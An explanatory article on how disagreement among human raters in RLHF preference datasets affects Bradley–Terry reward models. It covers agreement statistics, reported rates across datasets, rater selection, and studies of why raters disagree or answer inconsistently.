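# Low agreement among raters in preference datasets and what reward models learn from it

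## How preference labels become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it for qualities that no automatic test can mark right or wrong, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a letter. Usually, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives any response a single score. Developers then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce responses with high scores. The reward model replaces the human raters during this training, so its errors affect what the policy learns.

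Raters, also called annotators or labellers, choose the response they prefer from a pair. Two raters who see the same pair often choose differently, and the usual training method makes little allowance for this. It treats each choice as evidence about a single scale of quality that everyone shares.

### From a comparison to a training example

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote from the same prompt in February 2025. One rhymes neatly throughout, while the other rhymes loosely and draws on the fish's three-second memory. Neither poem is the correct answer, so a rater can only say which is better.

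The scale raters use to record their preference depends on the interface. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie, so the rater has to favor one response. Anthropic used the eight-point scale for early versions of Claude. Most of this detail disappears before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the answer to a chosen and a rejected response, so the training example consists of the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem. The example is the same whether the rater slightly preferred the neat rhymes or intensely disliked the other poem.

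OpenAI described an early version of the whole procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on the InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI paid only one contractor to label most comparisons, and it acknowledged in the paper that several labels per example would have helped identify where contractors disagree.

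When each pair gets only one label, the dataset can't show disagreement, because two raters who would have disagreed about the goldfish poems never both saw them. Developers also usually pool the data anonymously, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out, so the reward model receives the prompt and the response but no information about who judged them.

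### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of response A. Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

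Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the two scores is called the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the rater picks A, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. Because the predictions depend only on the margin, adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. OpenAI chose the zero point so that its contractors' own demonstration answers had an average score of 0.

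Where does the randomness in this formula come from? Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set of assumptions that produces it. Every response to a prompt has a fixed value, the same for everybody. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow a standard logistic distribution, drawn afresh for every pair, the Bradley–Terry formula follows. (Replace the logistic distribution with a normal one and the result is Thurstone's model, an older relative that behaves much the same.)

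The model allows for disagreement, but only as random scatter around a common value. A rater who always prefers the shorter answer does not fit, because that bias is consistent from one pair to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions, which it says are often violated in practice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says that researchers treat one rater's choice as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population, mostly without stating this assumption.

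Sun and colleagues also point out how little data there is for each response. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare language models, 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average. That is enough to estimate each model's score directly. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate its score in isolation. The reward model therefore turns the text of a response into a long list of numbers, its representation, and learns a function from that representation to a score. This lets it score responses that no rater has seen. It also means that a label on one pair, even a mistaken one, shifts the scores of every other response with a similar representation.

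### What a single label does to the scores

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the negative log-likelihood, averaged over all pairs. For one pair with margin d = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected),

loss = −log σ(d).

The loss is near zero when the model had already scored the chosen response well above the rejected one, and it grows without limit as the model's ranking becomes more wrong. The gradient gives the direction and size of the correction:

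gradient of the loss = −(1 − σ(d)) × gradient of d.

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so every label raises the margin in favour of the response the rater chose. The size of the update scales with 1 − σ(d), the probability the model had given to the opposite choice.

| Margin before the update | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
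| +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A label that contradicts a confident prediction thus has about seven times as much effect on the model's update as a label that confirms one. This is useful when the model is wrong, but when a rater mislabels an easy pair, the mistake affects the update more than a correct label on a similar pair would.

Each update is the product of the push and the gradient of d. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that this gradient grows with the distance between the representations of the two responses. They grouped pairs on which the model was equally wrong and found that updates within each group still rose with this distance. The correction is therefore weak when the model misranks two nearly identical pieces of code, one with a fatal bug, and strong when it misranks a pair that differs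 greatly in content and style. Xie and colleagues suspect that this leads reward models to overemphasise superficial differences.

Now suppose that the labels conflict. Take a pair, or a group of pairs that the model cannot tell apart, on which a share p of the labels favours A. With a margin of m in A's favour, the labels for A push it up with total force p(1 − σ(m)), and the labels for B push it down with force (1 − p)σ(m). The two balance when σ(m) = p, that is, when

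m = log(p / (1 − p)).

The more the labels contradict each other, the smaller the margin between the scores. The margin settles at about 2.2 when 90% of the labels favor A, about 1.1 when 75% do, and exactly zero when the labels are evenly split.

Because most pairs have only one label, conflicting labels usually fall on different pairs that resemble each other, and the pull towards zero holds only as far as the model treats those pairs alike. A large network can also memorise its examples and fit each label separately. OpenAI had a similar problem with InstructGPT. When it shuffled all the comparisons from its rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so OpenAI processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead. Analysing a single pair also doesn't show what the scores converge to across a whole dataset from raters of several kinds, which takes more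 theory to work out.

### Two ways to state agreement

The simplest measure of how far raters agree is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. It needs a baseline, since two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Chance-corrected measures subtract that baseline and rescale the rest, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, the most common for two raters, is

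kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When raters choose each of two options equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa equals twice the raw agreement minus one. OpenAI's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which gives a kappa of about 0.46. Raw agreement of 63% gives 0.26, so a ten-point drop in raw agreement removes nearly half of the agreement beyond chance.

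Quite different datasets can have the same kappa of 0.46 and the same 73% raw agreement. In one, raters might be unanimous on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, so a reward model would be trained on clear labels mixed with pure noise. In another, every pair might split the population 84 to 16, so the model would be trained on a mild, uniform majority.

The short conversion fails when the labels are lopsided. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how assistants should use a person's stated preferences, two annotators judged whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but their kappa was 0 because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. Preference labels are rarely this lopsided, since the order of the two responses is usually arbitrary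 and neither position is chosen much more often than the other.

Allowing ties also changes how agreement is calculated. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students judge 720 pairs from an Anthropic dataset, two students to a pair, with "no preference" as a third option. The students gave the same answer on 59% of the pairs, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either side. A weighted kappa, which penalises opposite choices more than a preference paired with "no preference", was 0.40. The short conversion, which assumes 50% chance agreement, would have turned 59% into 0.18. With three options, chance agreement is lower, roughly 36% for these students' answers, so the same raw figure represents more agreement beyond chance. For data with more than two labels per item, Dsouza and Kovatchev used Krippendorff's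 alpha, which has the same scale as kappa and works with any number of raters.

### Slips, unsettled judgements and tastes

None of these measures shows why raters disagree. Suppose two raters disagree about the goldfish poems. One of them may have meant to choose the rhyming poem but clicked the wrong button at the end of a long shift, a slip the rater would correct if asked. *Users as Annotators* (2025) raises a related worry that ordinary users who label responses while using a chatbot have no incentive to label carefully and may choose at random.

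Or the rater may have found the poems about equally good, picked one because the form required it, and might pick the other next week. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often this happens among people who compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 pairs, the overall figure is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, and the pairs were about personal matters rather than a contractor's usual work. Still, people this inconsistent would disagree with each other quite often even if their tastes were identical. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read, found that raters who went back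 and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the study interprets as indecision.

The remaining possibility is a stable difference in taste. One rater likes neat rhymes, the other finds them childish, and each would make the same choice again a year later.

Label noise consists of labels that differ from what the same rater would choose on careful reflection, either because the rater slipped or because their judgement was unsettled. Rater heterogeneity means stable differences in what raters prefer. Collecting more labels, or more careful ones, reduces label noise, but extra labels from raters with different preferences only measure their disagreement more precisely.

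The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Such a rater might not find a settled answer even after careful reflection. They recommend repeating questions over time to test for this, but the test would miss another case they describe, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters are consistent, so their labels look like a difference in taste, though clearer instructions might remove it.

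### Hidden context and shared cues

A reward model that sees only the prompt and the response cannot make any of these distinctions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The clearest example is the rater's identity. They also include facts that only the rater can see, momentary errors of judgement, and the instructions the rater was given, which are hidden when a developer merges helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which is which.

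In their main example, which is hypothetical, a company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions and asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. 80% of the users come from high-income families and would rather read something else, while the other 20% need the information. The reward model therefore receives labels that run four to one against the grant. It would receive the same labels from a population in which everyone was nearly indifferent and rejected the topic four times out of five. The reward margin is about 1.4 in both cases. It summarises the indifferent population fairly, but in the divided population it conceals a minority who may not find out how to pay for college.

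If raters' judgements of substance are noisy and their tastes vary, the most regular pattern left for a reward model to learn may be a shared cue, an easily detected feature of a response that raters favour on average. Length is the standard example, because anyone can see which of two answers is longer and a network can learn the difference from little data. Preferring longer answers need not be a mistake, since they often contain more, but a model that relied on length would also reward padding.

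Two empirical questions remain. When labels are noisy and raters want different things, does a Bradley–Terry reward model rely instead on shared cues such as length? Does disagreement the model can't observe distort its scores as well as make them less certain?

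## Agreement rates that datasets report

Two raters commonly agree on 60% to 75% of the pairs in a preference dataset, as Jin, Shen and colleagues noted in *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data in Chinese. Two well-known datasets fall in that range. The contractors who labelled OpenAI's InstructGPT training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% when the company collected its helpful-harmless data in 2022. Since chance agreement on a pair is 50%, the usual range is a fifth to a half of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

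### From Reddit summaries to research reports

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, reports agreement in unusual detail. Labellers compared two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers measured agreement only by which summary each person preferred, and excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent. On summaries from one baseline model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Across the training data, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons.

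Agreement varied widely around these averages. Researchers agreed on only about 65% of comparisons when both summaries were fairly random samples from the same trained model. They agreed on about 80% when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person, and on about 95% in cases they had discussed with each other. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead one person to defer to another, so the 95% is weak evidence that those comparisons had a right answer. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) reports that researchers agreed with each other on just 60% of comparisons in an earlier summarisation study by Ziegler and colleagues. Careless crowd workers therefore can't fully explain low agreement.

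*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters, who could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters, who scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The paper treats the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference.

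They report a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This version of kappa takes account of how far apart two answers are:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance between raters' answers) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

MultiPref uses a five-step scale. Two raters who slightly prefer opposite responses are two steps apart and add 4 to the total. Two who strongly prefer opposite responses are four steps apart and add 16. A slight and a strong preference for the same response are one step apart and add 1. The short conversion between kappa and raw agreement does not work for this statistic, so the 63% it gives for 0.268 is not a valid estimate of raw agreement, even though it looks plausible next to Anthropic's figure.

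Zhang and colleagues also counted diverging pairs, on which raters prefer opposite responses, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. These make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Although HelpSteer2's raters agree more overall, they more often have strong preferences in opposite directions, on 15% of pairs compared with 11% in MultiPref.

More recent figures are just as varied. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs and had to pick a winner. They agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, which gives a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.428. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. The short conversion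 applies here because there are two balanced options, so these two kappas correspond to roughly 75% and 67% raw agreement.

Jin and colleagues had three PhD students judge 300 pairs, with a tie as a third option. Agreement between any two of them ranged from 76.7% to 80.0%.

The lowest recent figure comes from *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on 200 emotional conversations between people and language models. Three annotators agreed on 57.6% of comparisons on average, and one pair agreed on only 49.1%. The annotators were predicting which responses the original participant had preferred, rather than giving their own preferences, and they covered only seven conversations. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people's own preferences agree.

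| Source | Who was compared | Agreement | Ties | Selection of raters or pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers | 77% | Left out | Labellers had to agree with researchers |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | Left out | Same baseline-model summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with each other | 72% | Left out | Labellers had to agree with researchers |
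| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four raters per pair | Weighted kappa 0.268 | Allowed | Individual labels kept |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters per pair | Weighted kappa 0.389 | Equal scores count as ties | Pairs with high disagreement kept |
| Jin and colleagues | Three PhD students | 77% to 80% | Third option | Random sample of 300 pairs |
| Lv and colleagues | Three of 16 experts per pair | 71.4%, Fleiss' kappa 0.428 | Not allowed | Experts passed an agreement test; weak reports removed |
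| Lubrano and colleagues | Three annotators predicting another person's choices | 57.6% on average | Scored by winner only | Seven randomly chosen conversations |

### Why the figures are not comparable

The PhD students in the table agreed more often than the report experts, but the two groups had different tasks. The students compared answers that Jin and colleagues had collected from 65 language models, the largest several hundred times the size of the smallest. Jin and colleagues grouped the answers to each prompt into five clusters and kept one from each, so the two answers in a pair tended to differ. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious errors or poor organisation and kept the two best for each question, because they considered easy pairs less useful for training. Their experts were supposed to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the closeness of the reports could explain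 their lower agreement without any difference in care or skill. In the summarisation project, the choice of pairs alone raised researchers' agreement from 65% to 80%.

Dataset creators can also filter samples after raters have labeled them. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their analysis. Agreement rates computed from the public version would therefore exclude much of the raters' disagreement.

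The treatment of ties can affect agreement rates as much as the choice of pairs, even when the raters and their opinions stay the same. Suppose two raters always agree on 60 pairs out of 100 and have no real preference on the other 40. If they must choose, they agree on half of the 40 by chance, and total agreement is 80%. Suppose instead that they can call a tie, and each does so on half of the 40, independently of the other. If a tie counts as a third answer, they match on only 15 of the 40, and agreement falls to 75%. If the researchers drop every pair on which either rater called a tie, 10 of the 40 remain, and agreement rises to 93% (65 of 70).

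Stiennon and colleagues dropped such pairs, which should make their agreement rates higher than a forced choice would. Lv and colleagues deliberately forced a choice. In their pilot studies, ties were concentrated on borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data.

The instructions and the form of the question also affect agreement. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a case study in summarisation, cites evidence that the annotation interface can influence how often annotators agree. Lv and colleagues told their experts to prioritise answering the question, then usefulness, completeness and coherence, when a report was better in one respect and worse in another. Such a rule leaves less room for disagreement among people who would otherwise weigh these qualities differently.

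OpenAI gave raters much shorter instructions for comparing answers from *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answers questions by searching the web, with answers people had written on Reddit. The shorter instructions were meant to bring the judgements closer to real use, but they still told raters to choose the most likely reading of an ambiguous question. This removes one source of disagreement that ordinary users would still have. In *AttuneBench*, the same annotators agreed on 57.6% of comparisons between responses and 74.6% of yes-or-no questions about how the participant had wanted the model to behave.

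The share of diverging pairs also grows with the number of raters, so a dataset can look more divided just because its creators collected more labels per pair. If 84% of the population prefers one response in every pair and 16% prefers the other, two raters disagree on 27% of pairs. With three raters, at least one dissents on about 40% of pairs, and with four, on about half.

### Choosing raters who agree

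Many developers test raters before hiring them, and the test often measures agreement with the researchers. In the summarisation project, new labellers judged a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The project kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. Lv and colleagues required their experts to match at least 80% of the researchers' labels on 20 practice pairs. They then mixed pairs with known labels into later batches and retrained anyone whose accuracy fell below 80%.

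Tests like these catch people who click at random or misunderstand the task, so part of the rise in agreement comes from less label noise. They can also remove people with different tastes. Suppose 70 of 100 careful applicants prefer concise answers, as the researchers do, and 30 prefer detailed ones. On pairs that differ only in level of detail, two applicants picked at random agree about 58% of the time. If the test rejects 20 of the 30 who prefer detail, agreement among the remaining applicants rises to about 78%, even though none of those rejected were careless and future users of the model will still be split 70 to 30.

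Lv and colleagues say they wanted their experts to interpret the criteria in the same way, not to impose a single correct taste. But their test could still favour one taste, because a practice label that depends on taste will count against an expert whose taste differs. The summarisation project has a similar problem. It selected labellers partly for agreeing with researchers, so the 77% agreement between the two groups is weak evidence of how often an ordinary reader would agree with researchers. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, though the margins of error for the two figures overlap.

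Higher agreement doesn't always produce a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels raters had given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but that including them was still better than dropping them. Dropping the workers with the poorest agreement did not help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement* warns that aiming for high agreement may leave only comparisons that offer superficial things to learn. Pairs on which nearly everyone agrees often differ in obvious ways.

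### What 73% agreement leaves open

Raw agreement of 73% is consistent with both of the datasets described earlier. In the uniform dataset, every pair splits the population 84 to 16, while in the mixed one, raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. The limit on how well a model can predict a rater's choice differs between the two.

A reward model that always picks the response most people prefer would match the label of one randomly chosen rater on 84% of pairs in the uniform dataset. In the mixed dataset, it would match on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others, or 73% overall. No model given only the prompt and the responses can do better on either dataset. The best possible accuracies therefore differ by 11 points, although the agreement rates are identical.

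The general relation takes a little algebra. For a given pair, let p be the share of the population that prefers the more popular response, and let s = 2p − 1 be the majority's lead, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Then

chance that two raters agree = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + s²) / 2,

best possible accuracy = p = (1 + s) / 2.

Because s lies between 0 and 1, s² is never larger than s. The best possible accuracy is therefore at least as high as raw agreement, and the two are equal only if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. For a fixed agreement rate a, the best possible accuracy is highest when all pairs have the same lead. Averaged over the dataset,

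a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

At 63% agreement, the best possible accuracy is between 63% and 75%, and at 80% agreement it is between 80% and 89%.

A model can predict people's choices better than people predict each other's, because a rater in the minority on a pair will usually mispredict the next person's choice, whereas a model can learn to go with the majority every time. Results from Jin and colleagues fit this explanation. One of their students agreed with the other two on 78.7% and 80.0% of pairs, but with the language model DeepSeek V2.5 on 90.3%. Each of the three students agreed with at least one language model more often than with either of the other students, although for one student the difference was only one percentage point.

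This algebra shows that Lv and colleagues are wrong to call their 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. Their best model predicts 65.7% of held-out labels correctly, so they conclude that it has closed most of the gap and that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs. But 71.4% agreement is compatible with a best possible accuracy of up to 83% on a single expert's label. Their test labels are also majority votes of three experts, which are easier to predict. If all their pairs were equally divisive, a perfect model would match 92% of those votes. Their model could be 6 points below its limit or 26, and the agreement rate isn't enough to determine which.

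Would more labels settle it? Three per pair are not enough. When three raters choose between two options, the share of pairs on which all three agree is always (3a − 1) / 2, whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs. Lv and colleagues also report that 57.8% of their pairs were unanimous, but this adds almost nothing, since 71.4% agreement already implies about 57%. The two example datasets start to look different only with a fourth label:

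| Outcome | Uniform dataset | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, all the same | 60% | 60% |
| Four labels, all the same | 50% | 53% |
| Four labels, split three to one | 39% | 27% |
| Four labels, split two to two | 11% | 20% |

MultiPref has the four labels this check needs, though its ties would complicate the count.

The summarisation project allows an indirect version of the same check. On the part of the training data with enough shared comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues replaced single labels with the most common of three, and agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If every pair were equally divisive and researchers chose as labellers do, agreement should have risen to about 78%. It should not have risen at all if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, because the majority of three random choices predicts another no better than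 a single one does. The result is much closer to the first case, which suggests that many disputed pairs had a majority favourite that single labels often missed. This is only suggestive, since Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the comparison and researchers may not choose as labellers do.

Even when raters are known to split 84 to 16 on a pair, anonymous labels can't show whether each rater's choice varies in those proportions or the raters form two groups with fixed, opposing preferences, as with the Pell Grant question. In both cases, a model that doesn't know who the rater is can predict at most 84% of the labels correctly. A model that does know could in principle predict all of them if preferences are fixed, but would still be limited to 84% if each rater's choice varies.

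Asking the same people again would show whether they belong to fixed camps or waver. Members of fixed camps would always repeat their choice, while wavering raters would repeat it only 73% of the time, the same rate at which they agree with each other. The little evidence on this comes from personal conversations. In the study of people's own ChatGPT queries, participants repeated 68% of their choices after three days. One *AttuneBench* annotator was also the original participant in one of the seven conversations, and weeks later he matched only 60% of his own earlier choices. Both rates are far below the 100% expected from fixed camps, but they come from only 11 people and from subjects on which opinions may be unusually changeable.

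Rater identities provide another way to tell whether raters fall into camps with different preferences or waver independently. If there are camps, the people who dissent on one pair will tend to dissent together on similar pairs. The summarisation project could have checked for this pattern, because 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. A dataset with one anonymous label per pair allows neither test.

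## Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues read pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters diverged, which make up 39% and 24% of the two datasets, and concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at people who had judged the same or nearly the same material more than once, and concluded that many labels don't reflect a stable preference. A developer who filters out disagreement that comes from taste ignores a group of users, while one who mistakes unstable judgements for taste may try to personalise a model to preferences that nobody holds.

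### Causes that show in the responses

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
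| Verbosity | 356 or 53 words on choosing a necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Hot pot styles in a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two levels of physics to explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting or listing ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
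| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong answer to a number theory question | 14% | 24% |

In the necklace pair, the user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift. Both answers are reasonable, but one is nearly seven times as long as the other, and a shopper in a hurry might not want six factors to consider. The PostgreSQL prompt is ambiguous, so raters have to decide what the user meant before they can say which response is better. One response describes itself as a database server, while the other acts as one and shows a command line for the user to type into.

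Each column adds up to about 160%, so diverging pairs had more than one cause on average. The three coders agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 for choosing exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples had 50 to 100 pairs, so a share such as 38% is uncertain by 10 to 13 points either way. The finding that verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets is more reliable than any of the exact percentages.

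Raters favour longer responses on average, but Zhang and colleagues show that length is also what they most often disagree about. A 60 to 40 split in favour of longer answers, for example, produces both a clear average preference and a lot of disagreement. A reward model that learns to favour length from such data reflects only the majority preference.

The errors category covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, not mistakes by the raters. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a person's rating of a response's correctness almost perfectly matches their rating of its overall quality. They suggest that raters disagree on these pairs because some miss the error or because they differ over how much it matters. Missing an error produces label noise, while disagreement over its importance is closer to a difference in taste.

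This method can't establish that taste causes most disagreement. The coders inferred causes from the text of the responses, which doesn't show whether a rater clicked the wrong button. If that happened on the necklace pair, a coder would still see a large difference in length and might record verbosity as the cause. The sample also contained only diverging pairs, so it can't show whether differences in length are more common where raters disagree than where they agree.

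### Asking the same person again

The taxonomy doesn't show whether a rater who chose the short answer would choose it again, and slight preferences seem especially unstable. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often failed to repeat their slight preferences after three days, so the researchers trained and tested their model on only the 291 pairs with clear preferences. A comparison of ratings with rankings in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) is consistent with this, since the average gap between two responses' ratings was largest on pairs where both methods picked the same winner.

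Raters strongly preferred opposite responses in only 28% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, compared with about 63% of HelpSteer2's. The other diverging pairs depend on at least one slight preference, which might have been different a few days later. This weakens the case that raters disagree because of taste, especially in MultiPref.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who scored inconsistently in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

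Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely explanation. They classed 25, including the greeting, as non-attitudes, or answers given without an opinion. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, or opinions formed on the spot. In one of these, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, including scores of 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt. In the last case, they thought the rater had a real but unsettled opinion.

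Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes. They treat this as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but the result follows partly from their classification rule, because they counted a case as a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference.

The Kanye West example also shows how similar the two accounts are. Ghafouri and colleagues infer a constructed preference when a response does well by one reasonable standard and badly by another. Zhang and colleagues take much the same feature as a sign that raters have different tastes. Conflicting standards can lead two people to choose differently, or one person to choose differently on different days, and we can't tell which has happened just by reading the response.

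We can't tell from the 44 cases how often people change their scores this much, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their large gaps. Their broader figures are hard to interpret. In the body of the paper, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs, or 20%, differ by at least 15 points. In an appendix, the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 pairs, of which 55% differ. The appendix probably counts pairs with similar prompts even when the responses differ, and giving different scores to different responses isn't inconsistent.

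Even the 20% figure doesn't translate directly into choices between two responses. Someone who scores more generously on Tuesday than on Monday may still prefer the same response on both days. But when two responses have close scores, a five-point shift in one score could reverse the choice, even though it falls below the 15-point threshold.

People seem more consistent when they describe responses than when they judge them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. They gave the same overall similarity rating in 16 of 24 cases and changed it by one point in the other eight. The sample is very small, but it suggests that general carelessness alone doesn't explain the instability in preference data. Ghafouri and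 colleagues make a related point about their own data, in which raters who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

### Reworded prompts and inconsistent raters

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked raters' consistency by searching the dataset for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged that three of them made the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

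The 16.7% is an average of three different results. Large gaps occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 24% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. One rater scored one of the reactor prompts 100 and the other 0.

These prompts may not be equivalent. One of the app questions asks how to find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and when Ghafouri and colleagues compared the other four pairs, they held that a stated protective purpose makes a prompt less harmful. The two versions of the reactor prompt averaged 80 and 65, which suggests that many raters reacted to the same difference in wording or meaning. The app questions averaged almost the same, at 48 and 49, so those large gaps must have run in both directions. They look more like inconsistency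 by individual raters, though raters may also have read the questions differently.

In each of the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be worse, for instance because it asked for a more graphic description of children abusing a cat. In 7.9% of cases, raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. It is hard to think of a moral outlook that would produce such a rating, although a single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was worse.

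Ghafouri and colleagues also asked what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and compared this with the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. People with above-median variation rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other raters did. Leaving them out flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts, according to the paper.

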